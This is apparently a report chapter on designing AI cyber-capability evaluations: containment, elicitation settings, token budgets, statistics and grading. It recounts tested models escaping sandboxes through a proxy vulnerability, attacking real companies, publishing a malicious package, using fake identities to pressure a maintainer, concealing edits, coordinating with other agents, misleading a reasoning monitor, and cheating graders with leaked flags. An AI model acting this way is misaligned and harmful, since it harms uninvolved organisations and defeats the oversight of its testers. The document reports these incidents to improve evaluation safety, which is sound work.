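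The detection times are the most useful part of the second study for anyone designing an evasion test. In the 13 trials with a recorded time, the defender took between 8 minutes and about two hours to notice the attacker. The paper's table lists four other trials in which the defender never noticed, although the text mentions three. Early detection didn't always stop the attack, and the attacker noticed after 8 minutes went on to take over all 12 machines on the corporate network. On the military network, one attacker tried more than 80,000 logins without being noticed but made no progress.

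An attacker that makes 80,000 login attempts isn't being stealthy, so the defender's failure to notice is more evidence of weak defence than of skilled evasion. Balassone and colleagues saw no traditional evasion methods in any trial, even when the model was imitating groups known for using them. In eight of the ten corporate trials, though, the attacker took over the defender's own tool for managing computers, which made its commands look like routine administration. The researchers left testing instructions that emphasise stealth to later work, so these trials don't show how well the model could hide if it tried.

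## Keeping the tested model away from real systems

In a cyber test, testers instruct a capable model to break into computers, usually with its safeguards off. This is safe only if every computer the model can reach is part of the test. In July 2026, a developer, a private evaluator and a government institute all discovered that their tests had not met this condition.

A model cut off from the internet may score lower in a test than it would if a criminal used it, because human attackers look things up, download tools and rent servers. For this reason, AISI used to give agents internet access in its cyber tests. But an agent that can download a tool can often also open an account, message a stranger or attack a company's website. It may also find the answers to the test online.

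One compromise is to let agents download software only through a server that the evaluator controls. OpenAI did this, and its models broke through the server.

### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during an internal test. The test used ExploitGym, a set of advanced exploitation tasks. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

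The test machines had no direct connection to the internet, but agents could install software packages through a proxy server that fetched packages from outside and kept copies. The agents found a zero-day vulnerability in the proxy's software, used it to get out of the test environment, and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to ExploitGym, and took them from its production database. They also used exposed passwords or keys to enter four accounts on other services, and used one of these accounts to relay their traffic and another to store data.

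METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and started to contain it by the time OpenAI's staff got in touch. OpenAI's security team had also noticed unusual activity, but it could have noticed much earlier. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) reported that an internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May.

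The agents were supposed to be in separate sandboxes, or isolated test environments. Blocking internet access alone would not have stopped them from cooperating, so evaluators also need to isolate agents from one another. They need to treat their own test equipment as a possible target too, because a model that is good at finding unknown vulnerabilities may find one there.

### Irregular's environments were online by mistake

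OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, all in environments built by Irregular, Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines online, and neither company knew until Anthropic's review.

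Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But most of the runs presumably worked as intended, so this rate is weak evidence of what a model does when it gets online and can't find its target.

Claude got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords and didn't need any new vulnerabilities. The models were running without Anthropic's usual safeguards but still had their safety training, which could have led them to stop. The three models reacted differently when they saw signs that their targets were real.

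Claude Opus 4.7 was the model in four of the six runs. Irregular had given a fictional company a name that matched a real company's web address. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated company, it found the real one online, stole credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

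Claude Mythos 5 found a document telling the fictional company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Early in the run it noted that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. It needed an email address to register an account, so it tried to get money for a phone number to sign up for one. When that failed, it found a free email service. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems.

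The third model, an internal research model, couldn't reach its fictional target. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the application as unrelated to the exercise.

The research model that stopped was the newest of the three, so Anthropic suggested in July that more advanced models might respond better. Its closer analysis in September weakened that idea. When Anthropic restarted the model from several points in the run, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

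By then Anthropic had found a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it could not abort its task. The run had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and it brought the total number of runs to seven. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

Models from other developers also attacked real systems while being tested in Irregular's environments. OpenAI (2026) described a test in which the name of a fictional target again matched a real website. The model had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access. It exploited a basic weakness in the site, then found and used credentials for running the site. Martin reported that a Meta model had compromised a real system, and that Irregular would not say whether there had been more incidents.

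According to OpenAI, Irregular paused the tests, added safeguards and said that the problems were no longer active. Irregular was still auditing its systems and planned a white paper on running cyber tests safely. Without a total number of cases from Irregular, outsiders can't tell whether the developers have disclosed them all.

### AISI's deliberately connected test

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on two cyber ranges. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took actions outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

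In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, whose code is public and can be changed through proposals from outsiders. It researched the people who maintained the project, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code. Mythos 5 also sent files and messages to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

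AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. With so few runs, the true rate for Mythos 5 in this test could plausibly be between about 11% and 35%.

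The runs also influenced one another, which makes the comparison less reliable. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents used what it had left. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, so its one bad run might have gone differently if it had been tested alone.

According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems that were off limits. It had no instructions on what they could use the internet for. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe the task had no solution within the rules. This may have encouraged it to look elsewhere, but some agents went outside the test even when they had the instructions they needed.

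AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged an agent sending data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour. It had no system designed to watch the test itself, so an agent that avoided Tor might have continued for longer.

### Operational failure or misbehaviour

The three sets of incidents began differently:

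| Test environment | Did the evaluator intend internet access? | How agents got online | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | They broke through the package proxy | Hugging Face and OpenAI, separately |
| Irregular | No | A mistake had left the machines online | Anthropic and Irregular, afterwards |
| AISI | Yes | AISI gave them access | AISI, on the fourth day |

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. The prompts had wrongly told the models that they were offline. Cyber ranges often contain realistic details, so a realistic target did not clearly show that the prompt was wrong. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both poor operational security and the models' behaviour. In September, the company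 said it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

The September analysis looked most closely at Mythos 5's run on PyPI. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the run in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly described such evidence as real only about 1% of the time.

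This comparison is somewhat unfair to Mythos 5. The copies were asked directly whether the output was real, and they hadn't read a prompt saying there was no internet access. Such a prompt is a good reason to doubt one surprising result, but not a long series of them. Suppose the model starts out 95% sure that the internet is simulated, then sees three independent clues, each three times as likely on the real internet as on a simulated one. The probability that the internet is real rises from 5% to about 59%.

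Mythos 5, by contrast, became less likely to acknowledge possible effects on real systems as its run went on. Anthropic's researchers paused copies of the run at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model decided to publish the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. By action 250 the figure was about 15%, and when it published the package, around action 1,400, it was close to zero. The model also admitted possible harm more often when the researchers said that its answer was private (27% of the time, compared with 13%).

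The researchers then edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real. Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous, so a mistaken belief can't fully explain what it did. Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real, and it became much less likely to attack when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A clear statement of scope would probably have helped more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5.

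This evidence is limited because Mythos 5's answers changed with the wording of the questions, and Anthropic relied heavily on other AI models to grade them. Anthropic's tools for examining the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that the model didn't believe what it was saying. Anthropic is also judging its own product, although the September account is less flattering to the company than the July one.

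Some of Anthropic's reassurances apply only to the incidents in Irregular's environments, where it found that Claude never tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal what it had done. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 did try to coordinate with other agents and conceal its actions.

Operational mistakes explain how the models in Irregular's environments got online, but not why Mythos 5 went to such lengths to publish a malicious package after recognising that it might be wrong. AISI's test is stronger evidence of misbehaviour, because the internet access was intentional and five other models stayed within bounds under the same conditions, though some of them may have lacked the skill to do what Mythos 5 did. AISI was also unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. At OpenAI, the models defeated the isolation in place, so a mistaken prompt or an open connection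 can't explain the escape.

### Testing whether models respect limits

An evaluator can test for this behaviour by building a simulation where the model can succeed only by breaking the rules. Anthropic built several such tests after the incidents. One is a misconfigured capture-the-flag task with no solution within its stated scope. Others require the model to probe or break out of its sandbox, and one imitates parts of the attack on Hugging Face. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in the capture-the-flag task. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, showed these behaviours about 30% of the time.

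These percentages don't predict how often a model would leave an ordinary test, since most tests can be solved within the rules. It's also hard to say how worrying the 30% is, because the newer models took harmful actions only after saying, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

The improvement has two possible explanations. Anthropic suspected that changes in training were responsible, and found that adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But a model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains the newer models' behaviour. If the second explanation is right, good results in a simulation are weak evidence of what the model would do on the real internet.

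Tests of this kind need their own scoring rule. In an impossible task, the best result is for the model to stop and report that it can't continue, but an ordinary capture-the-flag score would count that as a failure. The evaluator should also run a version that can be solved within the rules. If a model follows the rules in both versions but makes no progress on the solvable one, it may be too weak to break the rules rather than unwilling.

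Evaluators still need containment when a model gets a good result. If a model had a 1% chance of leaving the test in each run, and the runs were independent, it would have a 99% chance of leaving at least once in 500 runs.

### A checklist for containment

Most of the failures in 2026 had fairly simple causes, and an evaluator can check for them in this order:

1. Verify isolation. Before the first run, someone should try to reach the internet from every machine the agent might control, using every password it might find. Mythos 5 got online with credentials that it discovered during the exercise, so checking only its starting machine could have missed the connection. Anything that crosses the boundary, such as a package proxy, needs particular care, and agents in different runs should have nowhere to leave messages for one another. The developer and evaluator should agree in writing who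 does these checks.

2. State the scope. The prompt should list the networks the agent may attack, forbid everything else and explain what any internet access is for. It should also give the agent a way to stop if it finds no permitted route, and someone should check that this works. The prompt shouldn't say that the agent is offline unless the evaluator has confirmed it. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, so the network has to enforce the same limits.

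3. Avoid real names. The evaluator should search for the name of every fictional company, website and software package. Internet standards reserve web addresses ending in .test and .example, which nobody can register, but a model might recognise these as artificial. If that matters, the evaluator can buy ordinary addresses and use those. A package name that doesn't exist today is also risky, because the agent or anyone else can register it during the test.

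4. Confirm that the task can be solved. As well as spoiling the score, a broken task may encourage the agent to look for a solution elsewhere. Both Opus 4.7 and the research model went after real systems when they couldn't reach their simulated targets. A successful trial when the range was new isn't enough, since a machine can fail later. The evaluator should check that the target is working at the start of every run.

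5. Monitor the run live. The simplest alarm is one that sounds when an agent contacts any address outside the approved list, and it's better still to block the connection. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about action 30 and published its package about 1,400 actions into the run, so an alert would have left plenty of time to intervene. Monitoring the model's written reasoning is less dependable. Anthropic tried out a new monitor of that kind on the records of its three main incidents. It caught two, but Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated persuaded it that the third was harmless.

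6. Plan the stop. The evaluator should decide in advance what will end a run and who can end it, including at night, because the runs in Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The Australian guidance recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures and using short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. A complete shutdown covers parallel runs, too, as well as any accounts or files the agent has left on outside services. Staff should save the logs before they delete anything.

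7. Notify those affected. They may not know that anything has happened. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July hadn't detected the intrusions. Anthropic had identified the incidents on 24 July and sent its first notices on 27 July. A list of contacts prepared before the test saves time when a victim needs to change stolen passwords. It should include the developer whose model is under test; AISI detected its incident on 28 July, but OpenAI learned on 3 August that its model was involved.

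The first, fifth and sixth items matter even when the model behaves well, because they also limit the damage from human mistakes. The second and fourth reduce the chance that a model will look for another way out. None of the items would have been sure to stop OpenAI's models from finding an unknown vulnerability in the proxy, but live monitoring could have detected the models before they reached Hugging Face.

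### What evaluators changed afterwards

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most testing after making three changes with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests while they run, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. AISI had previously said that staff would have to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default, and that it would check that tasks could be solved by the intended route.

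AISI also decided to search past transcripts for incidents it might have missed. The transcripts contain close to four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Anthropic temporarily stopped outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused some of its own. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that the outside tests have resumed, with new requirements for the organisations that run them. Anthropic also added tests for the behaviour in these incidents to its pre-release checks. Its earlier checks had given no warning, partly because they had never included a cyber exercise that showed mixed signs of being real and simulated and that could not be solved within the rules.

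OpenAI tightened controls on its research infrastructure even though this slowed research. For outside tests, it said it would review how it agrees on scope, decides on requests for internet access, and sets requirements for isolation, monitoring and stopping a run. Most of these matters belong in the access agreement, when a developer can still refuse to provide a model if the tester's proposals are inadequate.

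The American cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency led work on voluntary recommendations for securing AI sandboxes. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) called the recommendations the federal government's most detailed on the subject. The Australian guidance followed on 12 November and is aimed mainly at the senior leaders who authorise these tests.

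Outside reviews have progressed unevenly. METR published its six-day investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August. Anthropic agreed to give METR an initial eight weeks to review the incidents in Irregular's environments, along with transcripts from outside the incident period and access to employees, who may share confidential information. METR appears not to have published that review by early December 2026. AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review its incident too. AISI published its own investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour on 23 October, the same day as Anthropic's.

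## Running the test so that the model shows what it can do

Once the network is built and isolated, the evaluator chooses which version of the model to run, what scaffold, tools and instructions to give it, and how many tokens and attempts to allow. Each choice can change the score even though the model's underlying ability stays the same. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as training a model with 5 to 20 times more computing power.

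### Matching the settings to the attacker

Beginners can install a commercial coding agent, and RAND expects this to keep getting easier, but few could write their own scaffold. Anthropic considers the scaffold the most lasting difference between ordinary misusers and high-risk ones, who build systems that let a model link the stages of an attack with little human input. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Code of Practice also requires signatories to use elicitation methods that match what likely misusers could do.

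These settings would be a reasonable starting point for three kinds of attacker:

| Choice | Beginner | Expert | State team | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Released version, safeguards on | Released version, with and without safeguards | Safeguards off; retrained for hacking if attackers could obtain the model itself | Exact version, who hosted it, state of safeguards |
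| Scaffold | Commercial agent, unmodified | Scaffold tuned on practice tasks | Custom system, perhaps with several agents | Design and every change made during tuning |
| Tools | Those supplied with the agent | Standard security tools | Standard and custom tools | Full list, including any internet access |
| Instructions | The goal in plain words | The goal and advice on method | The same, plus intelligence about the target | Full prompt and any hints |
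| Token budget | What the attacker could afford | Increased until the score levels off | As high as the evaluator can afford | Scores at several budgets; share of runs that hit the limit |
| Attempts | Several | Many | Many | Number of runs and successes; scoring rule |

An evaluator who has time for only one set-up might test the model with a state team's settings. A failure would suggest that beginners couldn't succeed with the model either, but if the model succeeds, a beginner might still be unable to do the same.

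The report should explain why the settings suit the attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 75% on this point. The developer had promised to match its elicitation to attackers' resources but hadn't stated its assumptions about those resources.

### Scaffold, tools and instructions

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long attack produces far more than that. McFadyen and colleagues used a scaffold that replaced the older part of the record with the model's own summary whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. Without a method like this, the model couldn't make good use of a 100-million-token budget. But the summary can also cause failures, for instance by leaving out a password the model needs later.

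Government institutes from several countries tested the effect of such choices in a joint exercise. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes runs of two unnamed models on two public sets of capture-the-flag tasks, Cybench and InterCode. When the testers removed the tool for running Python programs, the models usually found another way to run them, so success rates fell only slightly. But token use on InterCode rose to about 13 times its former level for one model and 120 times for the other. Under a tight token limit, the models might have failed many more tasks without the tool.

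More elaborate instructions didn't help. One model solved 67.5% of InterCode attempts with the ordinary prompt and about 62% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The other model's success rate fell from 56.5% to 50.8% when the prompt also included a worked example. The two models did best at different randomness settings, so testing both at the same setting could have put one at a disadvantage.

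An evaluator therefore has to choose between giving every model the same set-up and giving each the set-up that suits it. A shared set-up is better for testing how a particular product would perform with a different model inside it. Individual set-ups are better for measuring what each model can do, as long as the scoring stays the same.

Long attacks remain hard even when the model has detailed information about the target. When Jiang and colleagues named the vulnerable services in the prompt, identified their flaws and supplied the needed credentials, the best model still failed on nearly half of their automatically built networks.

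### How a scaffold changed Booz Allen's ranking

Booz Allen is an American consultancy that works for the military and sells cyber defence. Its 2026 paper, *The Offensive Frontier*, ranks 18 American and Chinese models on its Cyber Weapon Index, which averages two scores. One measures how well a model finds vulnerabilities in programs without seeing their source code, and the other measures how far it gets in attacking a network like a company's. Each model controlled an attacking computer by issuing one command at a time, with no added scaffold, because Booz Allen wanted to compare the models themselves. Claude Mythos came first with 80 points, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13.

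Booz Allen then gave "Claude Sonnet" an attack scaffold and reported that the model "rivaled" Mythos. Booz Allen did not publish a score for this test, the number of runs or a description of the scaffold. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* described the result as closing a 67-point gap, but that is only the difference between the two original scores.

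The gap may not have closed completely. Sonnet 5's 13 points came from a score of 27 for attacking the network and 0 for finding vulnerabilities. If the scaffold raised the first score to Mythos's 86 and left the second at 0, Sonnet's index would be 43. That would move it from 15th place to fourth, but it would still be far below 80. The other models might have scored higher too with the same scaffold.

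Booz Allen has a commercial interest in concluding that cheap software can make an ordinary model dangerous. It launched Vellox Labs Guile, a product for defending against AI attackers, in the same announcement as the index (Booz Allen, 2026). The company's finding nevertheless agrees with the result of the live competition described earlier, in which the choice of scaffold greatly changed one model's score.

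By 28 October, Booz Allen (2026) had expanded the index to 30 models, with Claude Opus 5 in first place, and was still testing them without scaffolds. It also marked models that had refused to attack without special authorisation from the developer, since their rankings partly reflect the access Booz Allen had. Testing without scaffolds compares models under equal conditions, but few serious attackers would use a model without one.

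### How many tokens are enough

In March 2026 Folkerts, Payne and colleagues published *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study of seven models on AISI's corporate and industrial ranges. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%, and they saw no plateau. The 59% was the largest gain, and it is proportional, so a model that had averaged 10 steps would reach about 16. For several models, AISI made 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain.

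Later results showed that some models do level off. McFadyen and colleagues plotted progress on The Last Ones for five models, and three were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped improving, probably because it had reached the limit of its ability. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had levelled off too, but only after completing most of the steps. On 71 separate hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

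As the token budget grows, further gains of the same size take more tokens. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 10 million to 20 million tokens therefore helped about as much as going from 50 million to 100 million, which uses five times as many extra tokens. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved at 50 million tokens but not at 10 million.

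A low token limit affects long tasks most. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A budget that is large enough for a small network may also be too low for a large one. When Jiang and colleagues added machines around the same attack route, the typical number of commands rose by 51% to 74%.

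The token budget even affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. At 2.5 million tokens, AISI put the 80% time horizon of the best models at roughly two hours. At 50 million it was 14 hours, although this is an extrapolation, since AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. AISI keeps the 2.5-million limit for some tests so that it can compare new models with old ones. It accepts that these scores understate what the new models can do, so an assessment of risk needs the higher budget.

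A higher token limit doesn't help a model that is stuck. In the joint exercise, one model hit the 2.5-million-token limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, yet doubling the limit made almost no difference. In more than half of all its runs, the model repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next at least once. The only way to find out whether a limit is lowering a model's score is to raise the limit and see whether the score changes.

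At AISI's 50-million-token limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. The beginner in the earlier example could afford about 100 runs at the average cost with their $1,000 budget. A small token budget is therefore a poor way to represent an attacker with little money.

### Choosing a budget by cost

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the cost of all the attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a model has these results:

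| Token limit | Cost per run | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $2 | 2% | $100 |
| 50 million | $10 | 20% | $50 |
| 100 million | $20 | 25% | $80 |

The cost per success is lowest when runs are limited to 50 million tokens. A lower limit stops too many runs before they succeed, and a higher one spends more of the money on runs that won't recover. The 50 million limit is useful for estimating what an attack would cost a criminal who can choose among many targets. It's less suitable for finding the most a model can do, because the success rate is still rising above that limit. A state team that wants one particular target would pay the extra $30 for a better chance of success.

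The evaluator must also choose between spending the tokens on one long run and splitting them across several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches on other kinds of task. On a set of difficult academic questions, one long run produced the right answer 42% of the time, while at least one of ten short runs with the same total budget did so 61% of the time. On command-line tasks, which are closer to hacking, the gap was smaller (66% against 72%), and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with the short runs. For The Last Ones, splitting 100 million tokens into ten runs would give each run 10 million, far fewer than the 30 million that models have needed to finish.

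### What a few runs can show

If a model succeeds in all 12 of its runs, its true success rate could still be well below 100%. The usual lower limit is the rate at which 12 successes in a row would have a 2.5% chance. A model with a success rate of p has a chance of p¹² of succeeding 12 times in a row, which equals 2.5% when p is about 74%. The same method gives an upper limit of about 31% for a model that fails all ten of its runs, since the chance of ten failures is (1 − p)¹⁰, which equals 2.5% at that rate.

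| Result | Measured rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 successes in 12 runs | 100% | 74% to 100% |
| 2 successes in 10 runs | 20% | 3% to 56% |
| 0 successes in 10 runs | 0% | 0% to 31% |

These are Clopper–Pearson intervals. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, consider them wider than necessary and recommend the Wilson method, which gives 6% to 51% for two successes in ten. The choice between the two matters much less than avoiding the common textbook formula, the observed success rate plus or minus about two standard errors. That formula gives −5% to 45% for two successes in ten, and exactly 0% for none in ten, which would mean that the model could never succeed.

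An evaluator would need 72 failures in a row to bring the upper limit down from 31% to 5%. At $10 a run, this would cost only $720, so time with the model may limit the evaluator more than money does.

Small samples also make it hard to compare versions of a model. AISI's first version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10. If both had a true success rate of about 45%, a gap at least that large in either direction would still appear about a quarter of the time. The newer version's three completions of Cooling Tower, which the earlier version never completed, are better evidence of improvement.

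For a large set of tasks, a few attempts at each may be enough. In the joint exercise, the uncertainty in the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts per task and changed little after that. But one attempt would have been too few to tell which tasks a model could solve, because one model solved 49% of the InterCode tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so on 57%. A single range has no other tasks to average over, so the evaluator needs more runs.

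### Repeated attempts and alert defenders

A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An evaluator could truthfully report either figure, so they have to state whether the score is an average across attempts or counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds.

The 89% also depends on the 20% being exact. If the 20% comes from two successes in ten runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 56%, and the chance of at least one success in ten more attempts could range from about 23% to almost 100%.

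Attempts are independent only if one doesn't affect the next. An evaluator can arrange this by rebuilding the network before every run, but an attacker can't reset a real company's network. A failed attempt may lead the defenders to change a password or disconnect a machine, which makes the next attempt harder. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of success, so the chance of succeeding within ten independent attempts is 89%. If the defenders notice half of all failures and shut the attacker out for good once they notice one, that chance falls to about 33%. If they notice only one failure in ten, it's about 69%, and if they notice every failure, it's 20% because the attacker gets only one attempt.

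Attempts can also fail for a shared reason unrelated to defenders. A model might score 20% across many companies because it can always break into one in five and never into the rest. Ten attempts on the same company would then give it no better chance than one. An attacker with a list of ten companies would still have an 89% chance of getting into at least one, so that figure is more relevant to criminals who will accept any victim than to a spy with a single target.

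### Deciding when to stop

If a model fails all ten runs, its success rate is probably below 31% for that version, scaffold, prompt and token limit. The interval accounts only for chance variation between runs under those conditions. If the limit was 10 million tokens, the rate at 100 million could be much higher. A thousand runs with a broken tool would narrow the interval, but they still wouldn't show how well the model does with a working one.

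To decide which failures to work on, METR (2024) recommends sorting them into three groups:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would help on almost any task. Examples are refusals, a cut-off prompt, and a model that gives up with most of its budget left.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical idea.
- Trade-offs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A model that checks every step may make fewer mistakes but run out of tokens.

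Evaluators fix spurious failures even in the final test. They try to reduce other failures on practice tasks, but don't correct any that remain in the final test. METR suggests ending the practice work once evaluators have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important types if new ones keep appearing. These suggestions were informed guesses, because METR hadn't yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

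Keeping practice and final tasks separate prevents evaluators from adjusting the scaffold until it suits the test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, suggests using a few tasks for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and the rest for the final score. With 50 tasks, that might mean 3, 35 and 12. Even if the model solved all 12, the lower confidence limit on its success rate would be only 74%. The guidance doesn't formally cover agents, but it says that much of it applies to them. An evaluator with only two cyber ranges can't divide them this way, but can tune the scaffold on capture-the-flag tasks and save the ranges for the final test.

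Another reason to stop is that more effort no longer helps. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model still solves new tasks as its token limit rises. If it doesn't, that is good evidence that more tokens wouldn't help with that scaffold, but they might help with a better one.

METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to beat the score. This check is fairly demanding because the second team needs access to the same version of the model and enough time to build something different. An evaluator with only a few days' access may have to stop before trying some obvious improvements, and should list them in the report.

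## Checking whether a recorded success or failure is real

Even a well-run test can record the wrong result. The program that grades a capture-the-flag task only compares the submitted flag with the correct one, so it can report a success when the model never used the skill under test. It can also report a failure when something other than lack of ability stopped the model. Evaluators have to look at what happened during the run to find these errors.

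### A flag without the skill

CAISI found a clear example in its old records of Cybench runs. GPT-5 downloaded an online write-up of the challenge it was supposed to solve, searched the text for the characters that begin the original competition's flags, and submitted the flag it found. The flag matched the expected answer, so GPT-5 got the same score as a model that had solved the challenge.

CAISI found three such cases by GPT-5 and one by o3. Agents had also found a Cybench flag that someone accidentally included in a configuration file. They often tried to guess flags but never succeeded.

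Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is for and how the evaluator implemented it. They report successful cheating in at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench runs and 4.8% of its runs on a private version of CVE-Bench. In CVE-Bench, the model has to use a known vulnerability to cause a particular effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. Some models overloaded the server instead, and the grading program recorded a success because it checked only for the effect.

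Several models found loopholes in the same few of the 15 tasks, so repairing those tasks would remove much of the error. The developers of the public version closed two loopholes, and *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that agents' success rates fell. Graders in other fields have similar weaknesses. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, describes an agent that scored 100% on six of eight well-known tests without solving any of the tasks.

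### Evidence from the target

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) generates a new flag for every run, so a model can't succeed by submitting an old one it memorised or found online. It puts the flag where a model can reach it only by running code without permission. Because the flag doesn't show how the model got in, an AI judge reads the record of each successful run and decides whether the model used the vulnerability it was given.

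This second check makes a large difference. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted as successes. The figures were 226 and 157 for Claude Mythos Preview, and 65 and 54 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 therefore looks more than three times as successful as GPT-5.4 when every captured flag counts, but about twice as successful after the check.

Most of the rejected runs still involved real hacking, usually through a nearby flaw that was easier to exploit than the intended one. An attacker would be happy with either. The number of flags captured is the better measure of whether a model can get in at all, while the number of successes better measures whether it can exploit a particular vulnerability.

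*ExploitBench* (2026) uses 16 flags per task to measure partial progress, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control. A program checks each flag over several rounds with different random values, so a fixed answer fails. Unlike an AI judge, the program always gives the same grade to the same evidence, but it can't identify which vulnerability the model used.

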